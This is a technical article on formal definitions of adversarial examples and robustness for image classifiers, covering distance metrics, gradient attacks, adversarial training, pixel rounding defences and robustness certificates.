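# Formal definitions of robustness and adversarial examples for image classifiers

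## Images, labels, distances and the first adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters on labelled pictures until the outputs mostly match the labels. An adversarial example is, roughly, a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the classifier's label. A classifier is robust, again roughly, if no such alteration exists.

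Both descriptions are incomplete. We need a way to measure distance, and a limit on it, to decide whether a picture has changed only "slightly". We also need a correct label for the altered picture before we can call the new label a mistake, and usually nobody has labelled that picture. Researchers have filled these gaps differently, so the same picture can be an adversarial example under one published definition but not another.

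### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. Common formats store each brightness value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a greyscale picture of h by w pixels as a list of hw numbers and a colour picture as a list of 3hw numbers, with one each for red, green and blue for each pixel. A list of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, so two pictures can be near or far apart.

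Papers in this field often use three sets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale scans of handwritten digits, each stored as 784 numbers, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A trained classifier is a function F that assigns one of k labels to every such list, including lists that look like static to a person. The last step of a neural network usually produces k positive scores that add up to 1, and F(x) is the label with the highest score. The ground truth f is the function that gives each picture its correct label. In a few artificial problems f is a formula, but nobody can write one down for photographs. A dataset gives the value of f at the pictures it contains, and everywhere else f stands for the judgement of a careful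 human observer. Test accuracy is the share of pictures held back from training that F labels correctly, meaning that F(x) = f(x). High test accuracy does not guarantee that F is correct on a picture that differs from a test picture by a few grey levels.

### Three distances and a neighbourhood

Take two pictures of four pixels each, an original x and a changed version z.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
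|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Change | 0 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.2. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up and take the root, which gives √(0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = √0.09 = 0.3. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ at all, here 3. (In colour pictures Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three values have moved.)

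The same change to an image can be small under one of these measures and large under another. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST picture white leaves the other 783 unchanged, so the L0 distance is only 1, but the L∞ distance is also 1, the largest possible. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of only 0.01 but the largest possible L0 distance, and hardly anyone would see the change. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these metrics matches human perception perfectly and decline to pick a best one. The survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, still lists the choice of metric as an open question.

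Given a distance d and a radius ε (epsilon), the epsilon-neighbourhood of x is the set of all pictures within that radius:

B(x, ε) = { z : d(x, z) ≤ ε }.

The standard radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 under L∞, which lets each value rise or fall by up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the full range. A value stored as 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, while a value stored as 3 can fall only to 0. All 3,072 values in an image may change at once and independently. With 17 options per value, the neighbourhood of one image contains about 10^3,780 storable images, too many to test a classifier on all of them.

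The usual L2 radius for the same photographs is 0.5, and neither the L2 nor the L∞ neighbourhood contains the other. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well outside the L2 limit. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the L2 limit but exceeds the L∞ limit. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the distance, the radius and the starting pictures x to which it applies (called "pure inputs" in a 2019 definition).

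### The discoveries of 2013 and 2014

People were attacking classifiers well before anyone looked for barely visible changes to images that would make deep networks misclassify them. Serban and colleagues trace the published work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing the messages' text.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the search as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x and a label l that differs from F(x), find the change r that

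minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to F(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The last condition keeps every value in the valid range. Since the exact problem is hard to solve for a neural network, they solved an easier one, minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The loss is small when the network gives label l a high score, and the constant c sets the weight on the size of the change. They then searched over c for an image close to x that the network labelled l.

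The search succeeded for every network and picture tried. Starting from correctly classified photographs, it produced near-identical copies that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. On MNIST, a network with a test error of 1.54 per cent fell to zero accuracy on its training pictures after changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel, or about 17 grey levels.

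The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than those changes, caused no errors in the same network. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits barely readable to a person, left accuracy at 51 per cent. The harmful directions also affected a second network. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two halves, trained a network on each, built adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43 per cent of the results, compared with 2.7 per cent under random noise of the same size.

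The optimisation problem in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" requires the classifier's output to change but does not refer to the image's true class. A solution is therefore an error only if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. The paper states this assumption in prose, writing that tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". This is hard to dispute for the AlexNet photographs, but it becomes a less safe assumption as larger changes are permitted.

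Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the change in advance. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range. They reasoned that, when the classes are well separated, a classifier should give x and z the same label if every pixel value differs by less than the image format can record. This condition limits the L∞ distance between x and z, and they looked for the most damaging change within a limit of this kind.

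"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these errors to many small input changes adding up. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the sum grows by ε times n times the average size of the weights. If the weights average 0.1 in size and each value moves by 1/255, or one grey level, the sum shifts by 0.0016 for a four-pixel greyscale picture and by 1.2 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any one input stays the same.

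Real networks are not purely linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are linear enough for the same trick to work:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Here J is the loss and y = f(x) is the correct label of the original. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value, and the sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. With ε = 0.007, this "fast gradient sign method" changed the output of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, without visibly changing the photograph. With ε = 0.25, it raised one MNIST network's error rate to 89.4 per cent, and the network gave its wrong labels an average score of 97.6 per cent.

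A radius of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, so the limited precision of image files cannot justify it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The permitted change was plainly visible, and the case for calling the new outputs errors depended on how people read z.

### Gradient search, adversarial training and robust accuracy

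The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back into the neighbourhood whenever a step takes it outside. Variants of this method remain at the core of standard tests. A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

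Adversarial training feeds such pictures back to the network. For each training picture x the procedure looks for the z in B(x, ε) with the highest loss and then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss at that point, which amounts to solving

min over θ of the average, over pairs (x, y), of max over z ∈ B(x, ε) of L(θ, z, y).

In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, a simpler version of this training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The label y in the formula belongs to the original picture, and no one checks whether it still fits z. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points.

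Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which F gives every picture in the neighbourhood the correct label of the original. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the pictures still labelled correctly, which can only overstate the true figure. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 that labelled 87.3 per cent of untouched test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under a one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Weak attacks can overstate robust accuracy by much more. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent, until Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded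 on every picture. To reduce this risk, Croce and colleagues run four different attacks in sequence, each on the pictures still labelled correctly after the previous ones.

Scores have risen since then but remain far below those of undefended networks on untouched pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from that ranking. Their mean robust accuracy at 8/255 is 53.44 per cent, and their mean accuracy on untouched pictures is 87.49 per cent. The most robust of them has a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent and labels 93.6 per cent of untouched pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier.

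At a large enough radius every classifier scores low, so a low score is no longer evidence about a particular classifier. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. That grey picture lies in the neighbourhood of every other picture, and F can assign it only one label. With ten equally common classes, no classifier could score above 10 per cent. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier report of 70 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.7 as a sign that the attack used was weak.

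### Four labels

Someone has to judge whether the true label survives a perturbation larger than one grey level but too small to turn the image into a blank grey square. Croce and colleagues use radii from earlier work, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the neighbourhood. Computing robust accuracy does not test this expectation about f.

Any pair of images x and z has four labels: the classifier's outputs F(x) and F(z), and the correct labels f(x) and f(z). The optimisation problem of Szegedy and colleagues requires F(z) to differ from F(x). Robust accuracy compares F(z) with f(x). A third option is to compare F(z) with f(z). In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the published definitions by which of these comparisons they use. All three comparisons agree when the classifier labels x correctly and x and z have the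 same correct label.

The three comparisons can give different results for a handwritten 4 with a narrow gap at the top. Suppose that F(x) = f(x) = 4, that a small change darkens the gap, and that F(z) = 9. Under the first two comparisons, z is an adversarial example. If a careful reader would now also call the digit a 9, then f(z) = 9 and the classifier has labelled z correctly, so z is not an adversarial example under the third. A definition therefore has to specify whether F(z) should match F(x), f(x) or f(z).

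## Robustness over a set of pure inputs

*Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses two definitions. The first compares F(x) with F(z) to determine only whether the classifier's answer stays the same. The second also uses the ground truth f to determine whether a changed answer is a mistake.

They start from the set X of all inputs that a person, or some other reliable source of labels, can classify. Within X they choose a subset P of "pure" inputs. They do not say what makes an input pure beyond calling such inputs natural, and in their experiments ordinary test images fill the role. The definitions are:

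- F is robust over P at ε if F(x) = F(z) for every x in P and every z in B(x, ε).
- An input z is an adversarial example for F if it lies in B(x, ε) for some x with F(x) = f(x) = f(z), but F(z) ≠ F(x).

Here B(x, ε) contains only members of X, so a picture that nobody could classify does not count against F.

The definition of robustness doesn't include the ground truth, so a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is robust over any P at any ε, even though it mislabels every picture that isn't of a cat. Eykholt and colleagues point this out about constant functions and therefore set two goals, few errors on the pure inputs and few pure inputs with an adversarial example nearby. They expect that gains in robustness may somewhat reduce accuracy.

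The definition of an adversarial example has one condition on distance and three on labels. The condition F(x) = f(x) means that the classifier labels the original correctly, f(x) = f(z) means that the alteration doesn't change the true label, and F(z) ≠ F(x) means that it does change the classifier's label. Because the first two label conditions make F(x), f(x) and f(z) equal, we can compare F(z) with any of them. The handwritten 4 whose gap closes until readers see a 9 is not an adversarial example, because it fails the condition f(x) = f(z).

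### A single brightness value

Suppose an image has one pixel, so an input is a number between 0 and 1. The ground truth f is "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" at 0.5 and above. The pure inputs are P = {0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9}, the radius ε is 0.1, and the trained classifier F switches from "dark" to "bright" at 0.27 instead of 0.5.

F labels all four pure inputs correctly. Its output is constant on the neighbourhoods of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but changes within the neighbourhood of 0.2, which runs from 0.1 to 0.3. F is therefore not robust over P at radius 0.1. An attacker starting from 0.2 can raise the brightness to 0.28, where the true label is still "dark" but F outputs "bright". This meets all the conditions, so 0.28 is an adversarial example.

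F is also wrong at 0.4. The nearest pure input is 0.2 away, twice the permitted distance, so this is an ordinary misclassification.

Whether 0.35 is an adversarial example depends on whether the original x must be a pure input. No pure input lies within 0.1 of 0.35, but 0.26 is 0.09 away and F labels it correctly, so 0.35 is an adversarial example if x can be 0.26. The published wording allows this because it never requires x to belong to P. Eykholt and colleagues probably meant to require it, since elsewhere they refer to the percentage of pure inputs that have adversarial inputs.

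| z | f(z) | F(z) | Distance to nearest pure input | Adversarial if x must be in P | Adversarial if x may be any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | dark | bright | 0.08 | yes | yes |
| 0.35 | dark | bright | 0.15 | no | yes |
| 0.40 | dark | bright | 0.20 | no | no |

F misclassifies inputs from 0.27 up to 0.5. Among these errors, the adversarial examples range from 0.27 to 0.3 if x must be pure, and from 0.27 to almost 0.37 if x may be any input.

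The label conditions exclude cases that few people would call adversarial. F is wrong at 0.28 and right at 0.25, and the true label is the same at both points. Without the condition F(x) = f(x), the correctly labelled 0.25 would be an adversarial example for 0.28. The condition f(x) = f(z) prevents f itself from having adversarial examples. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can move from 0.2 to 0.5, where the true label is different.

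Eykholt and colleagues add that if F is constant around an input z, then z cannot be an adversarial example, whatever the ground truth. Distance is symmetric, so if z is within ε of x, then x is within ε of z, and constancy around z gives F(x) = F(z). This is why 0.4 has "no" in both columns. F outputs "bright" everywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, so it is robust at 0.4, although its output there is wrong.

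### Why the definition needs P

Requiring robustness at every input, rather than only on P, would rule out every useful classifier. On a connected input space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces, a function that is robust everywhere at some ε above 0 must be constant.

This proof is not from the paper. Any two inputs u and v in the interval [0, 1] can be connected by a series of steps no longer than ε. F is robust at each point along the way, so the next point has the same label, and F(u) = F(v). With ε = 0.1, ten steps lead from black to white. For any other connected space, let A be the set of inputs to which F gives some chosen label. Every input within ε of a member of A is also in A, and every input within ε of a non-member is outside A. A connected space cannot be split into two non-empty parts with such a gap between them, so A is either empty or the whole space.

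The same walk can connect any two photographs. At the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, each step can change every stored value by up to eight grey levels. Two values differ by at most 255 levels, so 32 steps are enough to turn any photograph of a frog into any photograph of a truck, and a computer can store every image along the way. A classifier that is robust at all of these images must give the frog and the truck the same label.

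Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give a related proof in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. They take two inputs with different labels and follow the straight line between them to a point where the label changes. The classifier is not robust at that point for any radius above 0. They conclude that no classifier that uses more than one label on real-valued inputs can be robust everywhere. They extend the result to inputs that come in discrete steps, provided that ε is at least one step.

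They also object to the obvious remedy of requiring robustness only around a finite set of points, arguing that we would not need a trained classifier if we knew in advance which inputs would arrive. They are right that robustness over P does not extend to inputs far from P, so a claim about 10,000 test images does not cover every new photograph. But they overlook the neighbourhoods around the points in P, since even one photograph has far more neighbours than anyone could list. Also, a failure at the point where the label changes does not reveal a defect in a particular classifier. In the brightness example, f is never wrong, but it is not robust at 0.5.

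### When the ground truth must fail

Eykholt and colleagues remark that the ground truth itself may not be robust if ε is large enough, but they do not say how large. A second assumption in their paper gives an upper limit, at least for connected spaces.

Suppose every classifiable input resembles some pure input, in the sense that for some radius δ the neighbourhoods B(x, δ) around the members of P cover X. If X is connected, and P is finite and contains inputs of both classes, then two neighbourhoods with opposite labels must meet, so f is not robust over P at δ.

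This proof is also worked out here and is not in the paper. The neighbourhoods of all dark pure inputs together form one set, and those of all bright pure inputs form another. Each set contains its boundary because it is a union of finitely many neighbourhoods that contain theirs. The two sets cover X, so if they shared no point, X would split into two separate pieces, contradicting the assumption that it is connected. Some input z therefore lies within δ of both a dark pure input x and a bright pure input x′. Since z has only one true label, f changes somewhere in the neighbourhood of x or of x′. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to one class and all the others combined.

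In the brightness example, the input farthest from any pure input is 0.5, at a distance of 0.3 from both 0.2 and 0.8, so the smallest covering radius is 0.3. At that radius, the neighbourhoods of 0.2 and 0.8 both contain 0.5. Since f classifies 0.5 as "bright", it is not robust at 0.2. At any smaller radius, f is robust over P, but some inputs around 0.5 are not in any neighbourhood.

The proof needs P to be finite. Let P contain every value below 0.4 and every value from 0.6 upwards, and let δ be 0.1. The neighbourhoods then cover every input, and f is constant on each one. This exception is narrow, because f is not robust at any radius above 0.1.

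Elsewhere the paper assumes that ε is small enough that the true label doesn't change within the neighbourhood of any pure input. Under the conditions of the proof, this means that ε must be smaller than δ and that neighbourhoods of radius ε cannot cover X. With ε = 0.1, the neighbourhoods leave out everything between 0.3 and 0.7, so a classifier can be robust over P and correct on every member of P but still wrong at 0.4.

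### Do the images that people can classify form a connected space?

Both proofs assume that the input space is connected. The set of all possible images is connected, because any image can fade gradually into any other. But X contains only the images that a person can classify, so it may not be connected.

Eykholt and colleagues observe in a footnote that X is not convex, because a blend of two classifiable pictures may not lie near any pure input. A set can be connected without being convex, as a horseshoe is, so this does not settle whether some path leads from one class to another entirely through pictures that people can classify.

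The answer depends partly on whether people must label every picture. If they must, X contains all images and is connected. If they may decline, X excludes the pictures they cannot classify and may be disconnected. Suppose nobody can classify a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. X then consists of two pieces, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, and neighbourhoods of radius 0.2 around the four pure inputs cover both. The true label does not change inside any of these neighbourhoods, so f is robust over P at the covering radius. f is also robust at every input in X for any ε below 0.2, although it is not constant.

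For a handwritten 4 that gradually turns into a 9, the corresponding question is how readers label the frames in between. If they refuse to label a run of frames too long for an attacker to cross in a single step of size ε, the two digits belong to separate pieces for that attacker. Eykholt and colleagues present no measurements on this. Even if the undecidable pictures were excluded, a deployed classifier would still have to give an answer for any it received.

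### Mapping each input to the nearest pure input

Robustness over P is easy to achieve if we know P and the classes lie far enough apart. Eykholt and colleagues state this in their Theorem 1 for a max-margin linear classifier L, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training points.

Let P be a set of labelled pure inputs that L classifies correctly, and suppose any two members of P with different labels are more than 2ε apart. For any input z, let b(z) be the member of P nearest to z. Then the combined classifier C(z) = L(b(z)) is robust over P at ε and makes no errors in the ε-neighbourhoods of these inputs.

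The published proof is short. It says that b maps a perturbed input back to the pure input from which it came, and L classifies that input correctly. This is not quite true when two pure inputs with the same label lie close together. In the brightness example an attacker may move 0.1 to 0.16, and the nearest pure input is then 0.2. The theorem survives, because the proof needs only the label:

1. Let z be within ε of a pure input x, and let p = b(z).
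2. Since p is the nearest pure input to z, it is at least as close to z as x is, so d(z, p) ≤ ε.
3. By the triangle inequality, d(x, p) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, p) ≤ 2ε.
4. Pure inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so f(p) = f(x).
5. L is correct on P, so C(z) = L(p) = f(p) = f(x).

The last line shows that every z in the neighbourhood gets the same label as x, which is robustness. The claim about errors also requires the paper's assumption that small changes preserve the true label, that is, f(z) = f(x).

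In the example, the closest pure inputs with opposite labels are 0.2 and 0.8, which are 0.6 apart, so the theorem applies at any ε below 0.3. The faulty classifier F is correct on all four pure inputs, so it can replace L. The mapping sends 0.28, 0.35 and 0.4 to 0.2, which F classifies as "dark", and this corrects all three errors. The proof doesn't use the flat boundary or the margin, so any classifier that is correct on P would work.

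The limit from the covering proof also applies to the theorem's radius. If opposite neighbourhoods of radius δ meet, some pair of oppositely labelled pure inputs is at most 2δ apart, so a radius that satisfies the theorem must be smaller than δ.

Nobody has a complete list of pure images, which makes P hard to use in practice. The training set could stand in for P, but the theorem would then cover only images within ε of a training image, and a new photograph is usually much farther away. The experiments therefore replaced P with something simpler.

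### The experiments of 2019

For MNIST, Eykholt and colleagues mapped each image to the nearest image of zeros and ones, which means rounding each pixel at a threshold of 0.5. The theorem no longer applies, because these black-and-white images are not pure inputs with known labels, and two of them may differ in a single pixel. Rounding still gives protection because about 82 per cent of the pixels in MNIST images are close to 0 and about 8 per cent are close to 1. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and rounding returns it to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold.

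The experiment compared four networks of the same design. The attack ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent from each of 20 random starting points per image, and counted as a success if any of the 20 runs changed the predicted label.

| Network | Accuracy on untouched test images | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.17% | 0% |
| Ordinary training with rounding | 98.93% | 74.64% |
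| Adversarial training | 98.04% | 89.72% |
| Adversarial training with rounding | 99.29% | about 91% |

Rounding thus raised robust accuracy from 0 to 74.64 per cent without adversarial examples in training. It mattered more at a slightly larger radius of 0.35, where the adversarially trained network fell to 34.88 per cent, the ordinary network with rounding kept 64.11 per cent, and the network with both kept 87.13 per cent. Rounding also cut the time adversarial training needed to reach 90 per cent against a somewhat weaker attack with no random restarts, from 273 minutes to about 19.

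The other experiment used a coarser feature, the main colour of a traffic sign. A program T located the sign, assigned its pixels to red, blue or yellow, and took a weighted vote. A table G then listed the sign types possible for each colour, so a red sign could be a stop sign but not a blue "keep left". The combined system accepted the network's answer only if it was on the list. G depends only on the colour, so if T gives the same colour throughout a neighbourhood, G gives the same list. The network may still be wrong within that neighbourhood, but if an attacker makes it classify a stop sign as a blue sign, the system rejects the answer.

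Eykholt and colleagues attacked the sign network on 3,021 stop-sign images with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, trying to make it classify them as one of eight types of blue sign or as one class of yellow signs. T still output red for 93.53 per cent of the images that the network classified as blue signs and for 95.33 per cent of those it classified as yellow signs. They designed these attacks to fool the network, not T.

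They tested T separately by shifting one or more whole colour channels up or down by 8, and its answer stayed the same for about 75 per cent of the stop-sign images. Many of the failures were dark images with a bluish tint or images too blurred for T to find the sign. The definition of robustness requires the same answer for every image in the neighbourhood, including those in which pixels change independently. A few uniform shifts cannot establish this, so the share of images on which T is robust may be well below 75 per cent.

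### What later work found about rounding

The idea of rounding predates 2019. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) noted that handwriting recognition systems routinely convert scans to black and white before reading them. They suggested that leaving out this step might account for almost all the effectiveness of adversarial examples on MNIST.

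A rounding step defeats a simple gradient attack because its output does not respond to tiny changes in the input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually get around this by running the real rounding step when computing the network's output and substituting a smooth function when computing the gradient. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) used such an attack on an ordinary MNIST network with black-and-white rounding and measured 75.39 per cent at ε = 0.3, close to the later figure of Eykholt and colleagues.

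They also computed a guarantee against every possible attack for a different network, an adversarially trained one with rounding. This network kept 97.24 per cent accuracy under their attack at ε = 0.3. For each test image, they listed every rounded picture an attacker could produce and checked that the network labelled all of them correctly. The check succeeded for 96.43 per cent of images at ε = 0.1 but only 4.31 per cent at ε = 0.3, mostly because the lists became so long that 95.67 per cent of images exceeded the limit on computing time. The evidence that rounding is robust at ε = 0.3 therefore comes almost entirely from the failure of known attacks.

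On colour photographs, the gains in robust accuracy were small or came with a loss of accuracy on untouched images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 4.20 per cent at a radius of 2/255. Rounding each colour value to eight levels raised robust accuracy to 9.12 per cent but cut accuracy on untouched images from 95.01 to 83.66 per cent. Retraining the network on images with two levels raised robust accuracy to 46.44 per cent, but accuracy on untouched images dropped to 80.38 per cent. For an adversarially trained network at 8/255, the best choice of levels raised robust accuracy from 45.50 to 47.20 per cent. The robust accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network rose from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent at 1/255.

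Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the spacing of pixel values. Rounding works if the values form clusters that lie far apart compared with the attacker's budget. This condition resembles the 2ε condition of Theorem 1, but applies to single pixels instead of whole images. MNIST has two such clusters, and in the median image an attacker can move only about 47 of the 784 pixels from one cluster to the other. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, with no visible gaps between groups.

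Choosing the levels to suit the data does not remove the difficulty. Chen and colleagues explain why with another one-pixel image. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into many narrow stripes with alternating labels. If there are far fewer rounding levels than stripes, stripes with different labels round to the same value and accuracy falls sharply. With about as many levels as stripes, neighbouring levels are so close that a small change moves the pixel from one to the next. They compare an ordinary network to this pattern because the network's label can change within a very small distance of almost any photograph. When they fitted the levels to the pixel values in each dataset, the results on photographs were still poor.

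Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found a similar result when testing SABRE, a defence that processes each image before classification. Its developers had added a rounding step after he broke the first version. Once he corrected the gradient of that step, attacks succeeded on 21 per cent of MNIST images rounded to 0 or 1. With pixels rounded to one decimal place, which leaves eleven levels, attacks succeeded on all images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The protection on MNIST had come from rounding to black and white, which has no equivalent for photographs. Carlini also noted that a reported accuracy of 92.66 per cent at ε = 0.5 is impossible, because the same grey image is within that distance of every image.

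Rounding has since returned as a protection for large pretrained vision models, which are expensive to retrain. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested it on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, at 3/255. Without protection, the model labelled 94.89 per cent of untouched photographs correctly and almost none under attack. Plain rounding to three levels per colour gave 85.85 per cent on untouched photographs and 65.66 per cent under the strongest of three attacks, none of which took the rounding into account. Dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, raised these figures to 90.83 and 79.55 per cent when followed by a blur.

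Belousov and colleagues then built an attack that accounted for the rounding, and accuracy with dithering and blur fell only to 77.33 per cent. This attack may have been weak. In one of its settings, which rounded at every step of the search, the unprotected model kept an accuracy of 91.61 per cent, compared with 0.39 per cent under the original attack. Belousov and colleagues reported the worst result over all settings, but SABRE also looked robust until an outsider attacked it.

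Discrete image tokenizers apply the nearest-neighbour mapping to learned features instead of pixels. They convert an image into a sequence of vectors and replace each vector with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) found that this gives almost no protection, even though it resembles the function b in Theorem 1. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 93.6 to 2.6 per cent at 2/255 for a classifier built on one tokenizer, and from 99.2 to 0 per cent for another. Theorem 1 requires z and x to be close in the space where b looks for the nearest neighbour, but a small change in the pixels can move the learned features so far that a different entry becomes the closest. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained the part of the tokenizer that computes the features, so that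 the features moved less under attack, the same two classifiers reached up to 71.4 and 92.1 per cent.

Even on MNIST, where rounding works best, it keeps the classifier's answer stable whether or not the true label changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an MNIST model that rounds its inputs and is robust to changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. It also shows original images paired with altered versions that are within that distance but that people read as different digits. Rounding makes the images in each pair identical, so the model confidently gives both the original's label.

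## What a robustness certificate proves

A failed attack does not prove robustness, so researchers use programs called verifiers. A verifier takes a trained classifier F, an image x, a distance and a radius ε, and tries to prove that F(z) = F(x) for every z in B(x, ε). Researchers call this property local robustness and a proof of it a certificate. Local robustness is robustness over a set P whose only member is x, so certifying a list of images requires a separate proof for each one.

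Researchers need the ground truth f only to calculate certified accuracy, the share of test images that F labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that F's label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood.

### The certificate for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the proof takes a few lines. F computes the score w·x + b, which multiplies each input value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. It outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Under L∞, an attacker may add to each value xᵢ any change rᵢ between −ε and ε, so the new score is

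w·(x + r) + b = (w·x + b) + w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ.

Each product wᵢrᵢ lies between −ε|wᵢ| and ε|wᵢ|, so the score can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker achieves this by moving every value the full distance ε in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. The label therefore cannot change while ε is smaller than

|w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|).

For w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (0.6, 0.3), the score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, the absolute weights add up to 3, and the certified radius is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. At that distance the worst input is (0.3, 0.6), where the score is exactly 0. At a distance of 0.31 the attacker can reach (0.29, 0.61), where the score is −0.03 and the label changes. The formula is exact here. It can understate the true radius when the attacker's best change would push a pixel value below 0 or above 1, but it never overstates it.

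The radius becomes very small when a classifier has many inputs because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, small changes to each input add up. For 3,072 weights with an average size of 0.1, a score of 1 gives a radius of only 0.0033, less than one grey level.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A verifier starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes a range for every intermediate value, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the original label's score stays above every other score across these ranges, the label cannot change.

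Suppose a small network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25,

and again let x = (0.6, 0.3), now with ε = 0.1. The first input ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. So h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest score compatible with these ranges is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.05. This is negative, so the proof fails, although no input in the neighbourhood actually has that score: h₁ = 0.7 requires x₁ = 0.5, and h₂ = 0.5 requires x₁ = 0.7.

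One remedy is to split the range of x₁. The lower bound rises to 0.05 both for x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6 and for x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, so the score stays positive over the whole range. The other remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Neither sum can be negative in this neighbourhood, so the ReLUs have no effect and the score equals 2x₂ − 0.25, which is never below 0.15. When a sum may be either positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, and the resulting bound may again be too low. Strong verifiers combine both remedies.

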